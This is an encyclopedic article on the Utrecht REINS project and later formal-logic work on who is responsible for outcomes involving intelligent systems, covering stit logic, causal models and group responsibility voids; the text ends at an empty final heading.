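# The Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS) project at Utrecht University

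## What the project set out to do and what it delivered

Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS) was a research project at Utrecht University, led by the logician Jan Broersen from 2014 to 2019 and funded by the European Research Council (ERC). His group aimed to define responsibility in formal logic precisely enough for a computer to work out who is responsible for an outcome involving an intelligent system. They also looked into giving such systems their own moral and legal reasoning.

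### Losing track of one's own liability

People now leave many decisions to machines, such as when to brake a car, sell shares or correct a heartbeat. In its founding statement, the REINS team worried that people who delegate such decisions lose sight of the fact that they are still indirectly liable for the results. The project's name is a pun on the remedy, which is to keep the reins in human hands. The team's philosophical premise, stated without argument, was that only human operators and designers can ultimately be responsible for what an autonomous system does.

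Broersen's article on the plan, *Responsible Intelligent Systems* (2014), cites Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that some machines cause harms for which nobody is fairly answerable. Matthias holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. Society has a workable rule for ordinary machines that respects this condition. The manufacturer specifies what the machine does, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. In Matthias's example, a candle's owner is responsible if she uses it properly and burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

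The usual rule for assigning responsibility does not fit a machine that learns while it works. Matthias imagines an elevator that keeps adjusting to traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour during an important meeting elsewhere. No operator gave a wrong command. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since delivery, so nobody could have predicted what it did. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face what he called a responsibility gap.

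Matthias considered some solutions. One is to have a human expert confirm every output, but the cancer-diagnosis program in another of his examples is meant for places that have no expert. Another is to blame the manufacturer for selling the elevator without a proper warning. Matthias accepted this, but it makes the manufacturer responsible only for the sale, and still no one is responsible for the half hour on the 34th floor.

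REINS assumes that some human is responsible and that the difficulty is finding out who when many programs, settings and users are involved. A computer may well help with that. Matthias thought that in the hard cases no one is responsible. If he is right, a perfect checker would sometimes return the answer "no one", which is worth knowing but still leaves nobody to hold responsible. Broersen's group did not have to settle this before starting, since finding out how often that answer comes up requires an exact definition of responsibility.

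### The planned checker

The system Broersen proposed would take three inputs: a model of the intelligent system, a model of its environment, and a normative system (an organised body of norms, such as a code of law). It would then answer decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions to be solved by an algorithm, about responsibilities, liabilities and risks.

In *Examples of ERC Consolidator Grant projects 2013* (2014), the European Research Council presented the grant to the public by asking who is responsible if a self-driving car has an accident. A checker needs a more precise question. If a car hit a cyclist at a crossing, for example, the inputs would be a model of the car's control program, a model of the crossing with everyone on it, and the traffic code. One query might then be whether the car's operator had an option that would have ruled out the collision and whether the code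 required the operator to take it. A yes would suggest that the operator is responsible. If the answer is no, the investigator can ask the same question about the designer.

The project relied on existing tools from logic and computer science to turn such a sentence into something a computer can process. A formal logic is an artificial language with exact rules for what counts as a sentence, what makes a sentence true and which sentences follow from which. Because the rules leave nothing to interpretation, a machine can apply them.

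Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It adds symbols for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that", and rules connecting them, so that an obligation to stop, for example, rules out permission to drive on. In this logic a norm is either met or violated, with no degrees in between, so *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a proposal for regulating machine behaviour, converts each norm into a numerical degree of compliance. The second research question in the REINS plan also involved degrees.

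Model checking comes from hardware and software verification. An engineer describes a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and writes the desired property as a formula. A program then works through this model to determine whether the formula holds. A theorem prover instead searches for a proof of the formula from axioms.

Broersen divided the work into three questions, each with its own sub-project:

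1. Which logical languages can express what it is for an agent to be responsible, whether it acts alone, in interaction or jointly with others?
2. How can one reason about grades of responsibility and risk, relative to a body of norms?
3. How can a computer check responsibilities in complex systems that interact with people?

For the first two questions he promised new specification languages, covering collective responsibility and graded responsibility based on probabilities. For the third he planned for the group to translate its new logics into related ones that already had fast model checkers and theorem provers, rather than write a checker from scratch. This approach saves work but depends on the translations, because the existing tools can check only what the older logics can express.

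### Money, departments and people

ERC Consolidator Grant 616512, from the 2013 round of a scheme for mid-career researchers, funded the project. The entry *REINS* in Fabio Disconzi's online collection of EU project data lists the grant as 1,968,057 euros, running from 1 March 2014 to 28 February 2019. The ERC's figure of 1.9 million euros agrees with this, and Utrecht University's page *Prof. dr. ir. Jan Broersen* gives the same dates to within a day.

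REINS began as a computer science project. The European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2013 Results Physical Sciences and Engineering* lists it under PE6, the computer science panel, and the project's early web pages name the Department of Information and Computing Sciences as host. A later page names the Department of Philosophy and Religious Studies instead. Broersen also moved from computer science to philosophy. He was an associate professor in the Intelligent Systems Group, and by the end of 2018 he was signing his messages from the Theoretical Philosophy Group.

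REINS's *Project members* shows how the small team split the work. Hein Duijf, a mathematician by training, started a PhD on logics for collective responsibility in May 2014. Estelle Doriot followed that October with a PhD on grades of responsibility relative to normative systems, which is nearly the wording of the second research question. Allard Tamminga brought expertise in philosophical logic, and Niels van Miltenburg in the philosophy of action and free will. Aldo Iván Ramírez Abarca joined in August 2016 to work on logics of responsibility, hoping to use them in working AI systems. Sander Beckers joined in January 2018, for the last year or so of the project. He specialised in actual causation, the problem of saying which event caused a particular outcome, and had worked on it at Cornell University with Joseph Halpern, one of the founders of the formal study of causes.

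### From a checker to a theory

The group held its closing symposium in Utrecht on 11–13 February 2019. (The project's own post about it misprints the year as 2018; the correct year is in Broersen's *Call for Participation Symposium on Responsible Intelligent Systems, Utrecht 11-13 February 2019* (2018).) The provisional list of speakers included logicians, philosophers, and people from the Dutch police and the military academy in Breda, so the group was still interested in applications. According to the announcement, the project had started with techniques for checking the responsibility of artificial agents, but its goal had broadened to understanding the concepts that go into a model of responsibility and finding formal models for them.

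In the *Final Report Summary*, published on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, the team claimed "initial answers". It had proposed several formalisms for representing responsibility, all based on stit logic, a logic of agency whose central phrase is "the agent sees to it that". It left the programming to future work, and the project produced no checker.

The shortfall is smaller than it sounds, because the project never strictly promised a running program. Broersen had promised formal blueprints for a prototype, and the ERC's publicity also described theoretical groundwork. But a blueprint for this particular machine needed the translations into logics with existing tools, and the team listed none among its results in the summary. The project did best on the first of its three research questions and worst on the third.

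The announcements give no reason for the change of aim, but the final report contains a clue. The team wrote there that checking responsibility requires looking at how a system forms its intentions and tracing a bad outcome back to whoever designed that mechanism. This assumes a symbolic approach, in which programmers build the system from explicit rules that people can read.

That condition is awkward for a project about the responsibility gap, because a checker that needs readable rules works best where the gap is narrowest. Matthias had pointed out in 2004 that one can inspect and correct the rules of a symbolic system at any time, whereas a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. Much of the unpredictability that worried him came from neural networks. Some checking is still possible without seeing inside a system, because one can model its outward behaviour, such as how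 often a car fails to stop on snow. That may be enough to establish who caused a crash, but it will hardly establish what the car "knew" or "intended", and the REINS logics were meant to cover both.

### Work since 2019

Work on the logical side of the project continued, mostly through Ramírez Abarca. In the month after the grant ended, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) combined action, knowledge and obligation in one system in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) then added beliefs, which they measured with probabilities. They also reported that this logic is decidable, meaning that some procedure always halts with a correct answer to whether a given formula is valid. Decidability helps with automating such reasoning, though the procedure may still be too slow to use. Testing the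 ethical behaviour of AI by theorem proving and model checking was still a future aim of this research.

A year later, *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) distinguished four degrees of blame and four of praise, according to what the agent knew and intended. These degrees are ranks, so they answer the second research question without the probability-based measure that Broersen had planned. Ramírez Abarca defended his thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), at Utrecht in June 2023, nine years after the project had started, with Broersen and Duijf as supervisors. In it, he wrote that he wanted to help design and verify symbolic ethical AI.

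Broersen is now professor of logical methods in artificial intelligence in Utrecht's philosophy department. The university dates his inaugural lecture to 11 May 2020. The next project he led, from 2021 to 2024, was about using AI to help people stick to their intentions, such as giving up smoking. More recently he has argued in public that chatbots could spread accurate information about climate change, the subject of his interview with the university's news site, DUB (*Philosophy Professor Jan Broersen*).

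Other researchers have meanwhile taken up the computational question with their own approaches. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) formally defines a responsibility gap, in a wider sense than Matthias's, as all the combinations of choices that break a rule without any single agent being responsible. For example, if two companies can each dump a pollutant and the rule forbids only that both dump, either can ensure compliance by holding back. If the rule forbids any dumping, neither can ensure compliance alone, and every violation falls into the gap. The paper studies how to decide whether a more elaborate notion of responsibility closes the gap in a given case, which is the kind of decision problem Broersen had in mind in 2014.

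Mu and Najib (2026) came closest to the planned checker in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They extended an existing logic for probabilistic systems with an operator for degrees of responsibility, and proved that model checking stays in the same complexity class as for a closely related logic without the operator. In their running example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If they brake, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, they crash, and the question is which car is more responsible.

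Mu and Najib hold some cars' choices fixed, let the other cars do whatever best avoids a crash, and record the crash probability. The probability is 1 with both choices fixed. With only the first car's choice fixed, it is 0.6, because the second car brakes and may fail to stop. With only the second car's choice fixed, it is 0.2, and with neither fixed, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A car's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the amount that fixing the car's choice adds to the crash probability, averaged over the orders in which the cars' choices can be fixed.

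- First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two degrees of responsibility add up to 0.88, which is the avoidable part of the risk; the other 0.12 is due to the snow. The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. The method calculates who is responsible without access to either car's software, but it leaves out much of what REINS wanted. The inputs include no traffic code, only the assumption that a crash is bad, and Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. The calculation also ignores what each car knew, so the figures would be the same if one had detected the ice and the other had not.

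## How the logic decides who is responsible

REINS assumed that a computer can derive responsibility from what an agent chose, knew, intended and ought to have done. The fullest version of this idea is in Ramírez Abarca's *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023), which opens with a judge in Texas trying a driver for murder. The driver ran over a traffic officer who was holding up a stop sign for schoolchildren, and the prosecution wants the death penalty. The judge needs exact answers about what the law required of the driver and what she caused, knew and intended. Ramírez Abarca represents each of these with its own symbol in a formal logic and builds his definitions of responsibility from the symbols.

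### Choices and guarantees

Stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", represents time as a tree, with one past behind each moment and several possible futures ahead. A history is one complete path through the tree, or one full course events could take. Many histories run through the present moment, and a sentence such as "there will be a crash" can be true on one and false on another.

An agent's choice narrows these histories down. For example, a passenger boarding a train can sit either next to a stranger or at the far end of the carriage. He sits next to the stranger on some histories and at the far end on the others, and each of these two sets is one of his choices. He cannot pick a single history, because much of what happens next depends on other people and on chance.

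The sentence "a sees to it that p", written [a]p, is true when agent a's choice guarantees p, meaning that p holds on every history in that choice. If the passenger has a contagious disease and the stranger could catch it only from him, the passenger sees to it that the stranger stays healthy by sitting at the far end. If someone else in the carriage might also pass it on, the passenger does not see to it that the stranger stays healthy, even if the stranger does stay healthy.

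Stit logicians usually assume that agents are independent, meaning that one agent's choice never rules out any simultaneous choice by the others. Two passengers who want the last free seat seem to violate this assumption, since they cannot both sit in it, but a modeller can instead describe each passenger's choice as heading for the seat. Logicians disagree about the principle, as Broersen noted in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* (2010). Nuel Belnap thought that an exception would be as exotic as the stranger effects of quantum mechanics, while Brian Chellas doubted that the principle was correct.

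### Doing something knowingly

Agent a knows that p, written Kp, if p is true in the actual situation and in every other situation that a cannot distinguish from it. The formula K[a]p says that a knowingly sees to it that p, which means that a's choice guarantees p in all of those situations. Broersen calls this "knowingly doing". People do much that they don't do knowingly, as when someone sends an email and brings about many things without being aware of them.

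The train passenger comes from an earlier version of the same paper, Broersen (2009), *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*. He carries a deadly contagious disease without knowing it, sits down next to someone and infects him. Sitting there guarantees the infection, but the passenger cannot tell his actual situation from one in which he is healthy and the same seat is harmless. So he sees to it that his neighbour falls ill, but not knowingly.

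Criminal law usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Broersen thought the passenger had not even committed a guilty act. Such an act has to be voluntary, which means the agent could have done otherwise and knew what he was doing. Someone who is pushed off a building and kills the person he lands on had no alternative. The passenger had other seats to choose from, but he did not know what he was doing.

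### What triggers a violation

Broersen describes five grades of culpability in American law. The most serious is acting purposefully, followed by acting knowingly, when the offender is certain of the result. Broersen reads recklessness as knowingly risking an unlawful outcome. A negligent offender was unaware of consequences that a reasonable person would have recognized. Under strict liability, the offender's state of mind is irrelevant.

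Broersen treats these grades as different kinds of obligation, each with its own conditions for violation. He adds a sentence V, meaning "there is a violation", and defines an obligation by the formula □(trigger → [a]V). This means that on every history through the present moment (the □), if the trigger applies, the agent brings about a violation. He leaves out purpose because his logic has no symbol for intentions, and he groups negligence with strict liability because neither depends on what the offender actually knew.

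The table applies his five triggers to the passenger, with p standing for "the neighbour stays healthy".

| Trigger | Meaning | Broersen's label | Verdict on the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬[a]p | He does not guarantee the neighbour's health | Strict liability | Violation |
| [a]¬p | He guarantees the neighbour's illness | Strict liability, weaker form | Violation |
| ¬K[a]p | He does not know that he guarantees the neighbour's health | Recklessly | Violation |
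| K¬[a]p | He knows that he does not guarantee the neighbour's health | Between recklessly and knowingly | No violation |
| K[a]¬p | He knows that he guarantees the neighbour's illness | Knowingly | No violation |

The passenger's choice guarantees the infection, so both forms of strict liability apply. He also does not know that he is keeping his neighbour healthy, because he is not doing so and nobody can know something false. But he does not know that he is failing to protect his neighbour (K¬[a]p), since for all he knows he himself is healthy and the seat is safe. It follows that he does not know he is infecting his neighbour either. The verdict for K¬[a]p assumes that he sees no other source of infection. If he realises that the neighbour might catch the disease from someone else wherever he sits, he knows that his choice does not guarantee the neighbour's health, and he violates this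 obligation too.

The verdict on recklessness is odd, because the passenger had no idea that he was taking a risk. Broersen explains this grade as doing something that the agent "knows does not exclude an unlawful outcome". This describes K¬[a]p, yet he pairs it with ¬K[a]p. He kept that pairing in 2010, when he gave the name "knowingly recklessly" to the grade in between. As a result, the formula for recklessness is harsher than the one for strict liability, although Broersen ranks strict liability as the harshest grade. The recklessness formula applies whenever ¬[a]p does, and also when the agent protects his neighbour but cannot be sure of it.

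Swapping the two formulas would not solve the problem. Suppose the passenger has a cough, suspects that he is ill and sits down next to his neighbour anyway. He is clearly reckless, but he has not ruled out that he is healthy, so he does not *know* that he is failing to protect anyone, and under K¬[a]p he is not responsible. The logic represents him in the same way as the passenger who never thought about illness, because both men are unable to tell the same two situations apart. To distinguish the men, the logic would have to include how likely each thinks it is that he is ill. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen made this possible in 2021 by adding beliefs based on probabilities, but the 2023 logic leaves beliefs out again.

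### Three categories of responsibility

Broersen derived three categories of responsibility from this analysis. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it did so knowingly and intentionally. Ramírez Abarca gives each category an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions. In his table, q is the outcome, ◇ means "on some history through this moment" and I means "a intends that".

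| Category | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [a]q ∧ ◇[a]¬q | q ∧ ◇[a]¬q |
| Informational | K[a]q ∧ ◇K[a]¬q | q ∧ K¬[a]¬q ∧ ◇K[a]¬q |
| Motivational | K[a]q ∧ I[a]q ∧ ◇K[a]¬q | q ∧ K¬[a]¬q ∧ I¬[a]¬q ∧ ◇K[a]¬q |

The part of each formula that begins with ◇ means that the agent could have prevented the outcome. The causal row requires only that some available choice would have ruled out the outcome, while the other two rows require that the agent could have prevented it knowingly. The passive form of causal responsibility requires only that the outcome occurred and that the agent could have prevented it. Naumov and Tao (2023) treat "could have prevented it" and "made it unavoidable" as two separate approaches to responsibility, and Ramírez Abarca's active form requires both.

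In this logic, an intention is a set of situations that the agent is aiming for, and the agent intends whatever is true in every situation in the set. Any two of an agent's intentions must share at least one situation, which keeps them consistent with each other. The definition assumes that someone can say what the agent is aiming for, and it is far from obvious that anyone can do this for a neural network.

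If q is "the neighbour falls ill", the passenger is causally responsible in the active form, because he guaranteed the illness and could have prevented it by sitting elsewhere. He is not informationally responsible in either form, because he knew neither that he was making his neighbour ill nor that he was failing to prevent it.

### From responsibility to blame

Whether responsibility leads to blame depends on what the agent ought to have done, which can differ from what the agent had reason to think it ought to do. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen studied this problem in 2019 using puzzles by the philosopher John Horty. In one, someone lays a coin on a table and hides it from a gambler. A correct bet on heads or tails wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and declining to bet earns €5. The best choice is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Since the best choice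 is a bet either way, the gambler can work out that he ought to bet, even though he could easily win nothing instead of a sure €5.

They answer by distinguishing two kinds of ought. Every history has a value, here the gambler's winnings. A choice is optimal if, given the facts, no other choice beats it, and the agent *objectively* ought to do whatever all the optimal choices guarantee. For the *subjective* ought, one choice beats another only if it is at least as good in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, and better in at least one. The gambler objectively ought to bet, but he has no subjective duty to bet, because any bet could turn out worse than declining. If declining also earned €10, he would have a subjective duty to decline, since a bet could never do better and might do worse.

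In another version, only a correct bet pays anything. The gambler knows that he objectively ought to win, but this is useless to him because he cannot knowingly win. Subjective oughts avoid this problem because they require only what the agent can knowingly do.

In the 2023 logic, an agent is blamed for failing to do what it ought to do. Blame is most serious when the agent had both an objective and a subjective duty, less serious when the duty was only subjective, and less serious still when it was only objective. An agent with neither duty is normally not blamed. Within each level, the degree of blame is low if the agent is only causally responsible, medium if it also acted knowingly, and high if it acted intentionally as well.

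The passenger objectively ought to have sat elsewhere. If the seat next to the stranger is nicer, neither seat beats the other from his point of view, because he would be better off next to the stranger if he is healthy. He therefore has no subjective duty and gets the lightest level of blame. But if the two seats are equally good, sitting apart can never do worse and might do better. He then subjectively ought to sit apart, and his blame rises to the gravest level, although he has still never thought of illness. As with recklessness, the problem is that the logic treats a possibility someone has not ruled out as one he should take into account.

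Ramírez Abarca and Broersen had one more degree of blame in their 2022 paper, for an agent who acts intentionally but without knowing it. Their formula for it contradicts itself, since it requires the agent to see to something that does not happen. A negation sign is probably missing. This degree is unnecessary in the 2023 version because motivational responsibility there includes knowledge.

### What a computer can do with the logic

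To automate such reasoning, one needs rules of proof that are sound, so that they never prove anything false, and complete, so that they prove every formula that is true in all models. Ramírez Abarca showed that his rules are sound, but in 2023 he did not know whether they are complete. He had a complete set of rules for a variant that uses two separate scales of value, one for objective and one for subjective oughts. However, the variant gives up the sensible principle that an agent can never have a subjective duty to do the opposite of what it objectively ought to do. He also left open whether the original logic is decidable and how to implement it.

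Researchers have made more progress with simpler logics. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives an algorithm for a logic of choice and obligation based on Horty's work. Given a formula, the algorithm always halts with either a proof or a counter-model, a small model in which the formula is false. A proof search could otherwise keep adding new situations forever, so the algorithm checks whether a new situation repeats an earlier one.

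In one of Lyon and van Berkel's examples, Yara has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon, and she will be on time if she walks. The algorithm finds a counter-model in which she arrives on time by other means, so she has no duty to walk. If walking is the only way to be on time, it finds a proof that she has to walk. They call this duty checking. The same algorithm can check whether a planned action complies with a set of norms and whether an agent can fulfil all its duties together. For example, Yara cannot keep both promises if she has also promised to collect a parcel before noon and has time for only one errand.

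This is close to what the REINS checker would have needed, but it does not cover knowledge or intention, so it could not distinguish the ignorant passenger from a poisoner. Lyon and van Berkel leave knowledge and the writing of a theorem prover to future work. Speed is another obstacle. They cite a proof that deciding formulas about several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without obligations, so in the worst case the running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula.

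Others have put stit logic to more practical use. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses it to state the obligations of software that learns from rewards. It relies on translating the software's decision problem into a stit model whose optimal actions are exactly those that are best for the software's long-run reward. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) includes machine-readable code for a deontic logic with a stit operator.

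### The rival approach: causal models

The main alternative starts from causes, and one of its proponents, Sander Beckers, belonged to the project. He spoke on the causal conditions for moral responsibility at the closing symposium, according to the programme that REINS put online. His later *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes a situation using a list of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. In this paper, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

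Beckers takes an example from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. Two assassins shoot at the same time, and both bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. In the equation for this case, the victim dies if at least one assassin shoots. On a well-known definition, a cause is a necessary part of a set of facts that is sufficient for the effect. Each shot is sufficient by itself, so it is the only member of such a set and necessary to it. Each shot is therefore a cause. Beckers considers both assassins clearly responsible, although neither could have prevented the death.

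Under the 2023 stit definitions, neither assassin is responsible, at least as an individual, for that reason. Even an assassin who kills the victim alone while the other holds his fire is not responsible. Had he held his fire too, the other might still have shot, so none of his choices guaranteed the victim's survival. Ramírez Abarca acknowledged that his condition is lenient on blameworthy agents and defended it mainly because it keeps the relation between the active and passive forms simple. Stit logic does not require this leniency, since Broersen's earlier papers also use a weaker condition, that the outcome was not already inevitable, under which both assassins are responsible.

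Stit logic has more trouble with preemption, where one cause takes effect before another can. In the standard example, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) repeats, Jim is both stabbed and poisoned, and he dies. Suppose the knife kills him before the poison has any effect. Only the stabber killed him, but both attackers made a choice that guaranteed his death, so stit logic gives the same verdict on both. A causal model can distinguish them by including a variable for whether the poison took effect. A stit logician could instead ask who saw to it that Jim died *of poison*, but would then have to know the cause of death before building the model.

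The two approaches also differ in how they treat ignorance. Beckers requires agents to minimise the probability, by their own estimate, of a bad outcome and, where possible, of being its cause. A passenger who is sure that he is healthy meets this requirement wherever he sits. One who suspects that he is ill fails it, because he could have lowered the risk by sitting elsewhere. Broersen's formulas for recklessness could not distinguish between these two passengers.

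Causal models also have gaps. Beckers's definition has no place for intentions or obligations, and he says responsibility must be established before one can ask about blame. He also assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. Because of these gaps, *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, a master's thesis at Utrecht, tries to connect causal models with stit logic, and notes that few people have studied how they relate. *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT* accepts that stit logic cannot fully capture causal reasoning. It also finds counterexamples to every stit definition it examines, and concludes that counterexamples alone cannot show which definition is best.

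Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, argue that causing harm is only one ground for responsibility and that raising the probability of harm is another. The law also punishes failed attempts. In one of their examples, a self-driving car encounters a deer. It can swerve, which avoids a crash with some probability, or keep going, in which case it crashes unless the deer moves. Suppose swerving would have worked 95 times out of 100, but the car keeps going and hits the deer. On the 2023 stit definitions, the car is not responsible, even passively, because swerving, like almost any choice in traffic, would not have guaranteed safety. Hiller and colleagues would instead measure how much the car's choice raised the probability of a crash.

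## Can a group be responsible when no member is?

The stit definitions pick out responsible individuals, but many harmful decisions come from committees, companies and governments. A responsibility void is an outcome for which a group is responsible although none of its members is. Hein Duijf, who wrote his PhD within REINS, studied whether such voids exist and how to prevent them.

### The hiring committee

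*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2022), which REINS partly funded, describes a committee of three that must decide whether to invite a candidate to a job interview. The rules call for an invitation only if she is a good researcher, is a good teacher and will fulfil her administrative duties. The members vote on each criterion separately, and the majority decides whether she meets it.

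| Question | A | B | C | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is she a good researcher? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is she a good teacher? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will she do her administrative duties? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should she be invited? | No | No | No | Yes |

Each of the three members thinks the candidate fails a different criterion, so each would turn her down. But every criterion gets two votes out of three, so the committee invites her. Suppose the invitation turns out to be a mistake.

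Discussing a similar case in 2007, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that no member was responsible, because all of them had opposed the result. He concluded that the group itself has to bear responsibility, since otherwise nobody would answer for some abuses.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who also came up with the example of the two assassins, disagreed. In 2011 they argued that a member shares responsibility for a decision if she had a better way of avoiding it. Each committee member had a better way, which was to vote no on all three criteria. None did, so all three are responsible.

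This reply works only if members may vote against their own opinions. Member A, for example, believes the candidate is a good teacher but would have to vote otherwise. Braham and van Hees saw no problem with this, since people often vote strategically. If the members had to vote honestly, however, they had no alternative, and Pettit is right.

### Which procedures leave a void

Duijf and Van De Putte allow for untruthful votes and ask whether responsibility voids can still arise. They assume that members know the rules but have no idea how the others will vote. As with the subjective ought, one vote is better than another for avoiding a decision if it never does worse, however the others vote, and sometimes does better. A member is responsible for the group's decision if some other vote was better than hers for avoiding it.

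In the hiring committee, voting no on everything is the best way for a member to prevent an invitation. An invitation requires two yes votes on each criterion, so at least two members must have voted yes on something, and they are responsible for the invitation. There is never a responsibility void, even if all three vote yes on everything and no single member could have changed the result. But the definition is demanding, because a member can avoid responsibility for a rejection only by voting yes on everything. A, with her honest mixed vote, is therefore responsible whichever way the committee decides.

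Under the 2023 stit definitions, no member is responsible for the invitation, because none could have guaranteed a rejection against the votes of the other two. So the dispute is about both honesty and whether people are responsible for an outcome when they could have ruled it out or when they did not do their best to avoid it.

Even on Duijf and Van De Putte's definition, some procedures leave voids. In their example, three experts advise a government on a farm policy by voting on three questions:

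- Would the policy create significant inequality among farmers?
- Would it produce a food surplus?
- Does society need a surplus?

The committee adopts the policy if the majority sees no inequality and the majority answers to the other two questions, whether there is a surplus and whether society needs one, are both yes or both no.

Suppose all three experts answer that there is no inequality, that there will be a surplus and that nobody needs it. The committee rejects the policy. To avoid this, an expert could have denied the surplus, so that her own answers matched. But if one colleague had said yes to both surplus and need, and the other had said yes only to need, denying the surplus would have led to rejection, while her actual vote would have led to adoption.

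She could instead have said that society needs the surplus. That could have backfired too, if one colleague had said no to everything and the other had said yes only to the question of need. No other vote beats the one she cast, and the same is true of her colleagues' votes, so none of them is responsible for the rejection.

This void is stranger than Pettit's because the experts' own answers support the result, whereas his committee members all opposed it. The experts escape responsibility because they know nothing about each other's votes, so almost any change of vote might make things worse. Experts who had talked beforehand would have less of an excuse. Duijf and Van De Putte leave such cases to future work.

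The hiring rule is *monotonic*, meaning that each criterion always counts in the same direction if it counts at all. A yes on research can help the candidate but never hurt her. The farm rule is not monotonic, because a surplus counts for the policy if society needs it and against the policy if not.

Duijf and Van De Putte proved that monotonic rules exclude voids. Under such a rule, each criterion that matters has a best answer for avoiding a given decision. If all members give those answers, the majority does too, and the group does not take the decision. So if the group does take it, at least one member answered differently and is responsible. Some non-monotonic rules also exclude voids. The proof does not cover procedures that require a unanimous vote on a criterion.

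A common way of sorting applications fails the test. Suppose a committee invites candidates who meet all three criteria, rejects those who meet none, and discusses the rest at a meeting. A yes vote can move a candidate into or out of the middle group, so neither a yes nor a no is the better vote for avoiding a discussion. Nobody is therefore responsible for putting a candidate in the middle group, which is harmless unless the delay does damage.

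Excluding voids also has a drawback. Braham and van Hees proved in *Voids or Fragmentation* that if no member can dictate the outcome, a procedure can avoid voids only by allowing different members to be responsible for different features of the outcome. In one of their examples, an economics department is choosing between two social choice theorists, Alice and Ben, and an econometrician, Charlie. Three members each vote for a different candidate, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is not responsible for the hiring of a man, but she is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist, since she could have voted for Charlie.

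### Intending, causing and failing to coordinate

Duijf had already given a broader answer in his thesis, *Let's do it!* (2018). He distinguished between groups that cause a bad outcome, groups that knowingly bring it about and groups that intend it. If a group intends a wrong, every member intentionally takes part in it, so each is complicit and therefore blameworthy, even those whose contribution made no difference. If the group merely causes the outcome, it may be responsible even though no member is.

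One can exclude voids of this second kind by ensuring that the group fails in its duty only if some member fails in hers. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf (2017) studied how a publicly adopted plan could achieve this, and worked out when such a plan successfully coordinates the members' actions. If the group fulfils its obligation whenever everyone follows the plan, then a failure means that somebody did not follow it.

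The duty to follow such a plan belongs to people as members of the group. Tamminga and Hindriks argue that a group can have an obligation to bring something about even if no individual in it has that obligation. Each member instead has an obligation, as a member, to help the group succeed. Tamminga and Hindriks take this to support collectivism, the view that talk of group obligations does not reduce to talk of individual ones.

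Duijf's paper *Responsibility voids and cooperation*, from the same year as his thesis, distinguishes between competitive and cooperative settings. People who compete ask "What should I do?", while people who cooperate ask "What should we do?" and then do their part. He argued that competitive settings have no responsibility voids. If the members were right to think only of themselves, they did not form a group that could be responsible, and if they should have cooperated, those who did not are to blame.

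The first half of this argument removes the void by denying that the group is responsible, which leaves a harm that nobody is responsible for. Duijf accepts that the result may be a tragedy, but distinguishing a tragedy from a void will do little to reassure someone who worries about Matthias's responsibility gap.

Cooperative settings can have voids, under conditions that depend on what the members are uncertain about. They may be uncertain about the facts. If the hiring committee's candidate turns out to be a poor researcher, B and C are the most blameworthy, because they misjudged her research. But if they had good reasons for their judgement, nobody is to blame. Duijf noticed that a committee of experts can therefore leave a void where a committee of laypeople would not, since experts' mistakes are more often justified.

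Members may also be uncertain about what the others will do. In Duijf's example, a footballer must pass left or right while her teammate runs left or right, with no time to communicate. She passes left, he runs right, and the team loses. Each can complain that the other should have guessed correctly, and neither complaint is better than the other. Braham and van Hees reach the same verdict about two friends who go to different meeting places, so this kind of void does not depend on one definition.

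An agreement or a convention would solve the problem. One could reasonably blame the friends for forgetting to discuss where to meet. The footballers had no chance to discuss their move during the match, although their team could have practised it.

Duijf returned to the subject in a book, *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022), which also covers voids involving AI systems. He models several definitions of responsibility rather than settling on one, and looks for the conditions under which each rules out voids.

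### Taking turns

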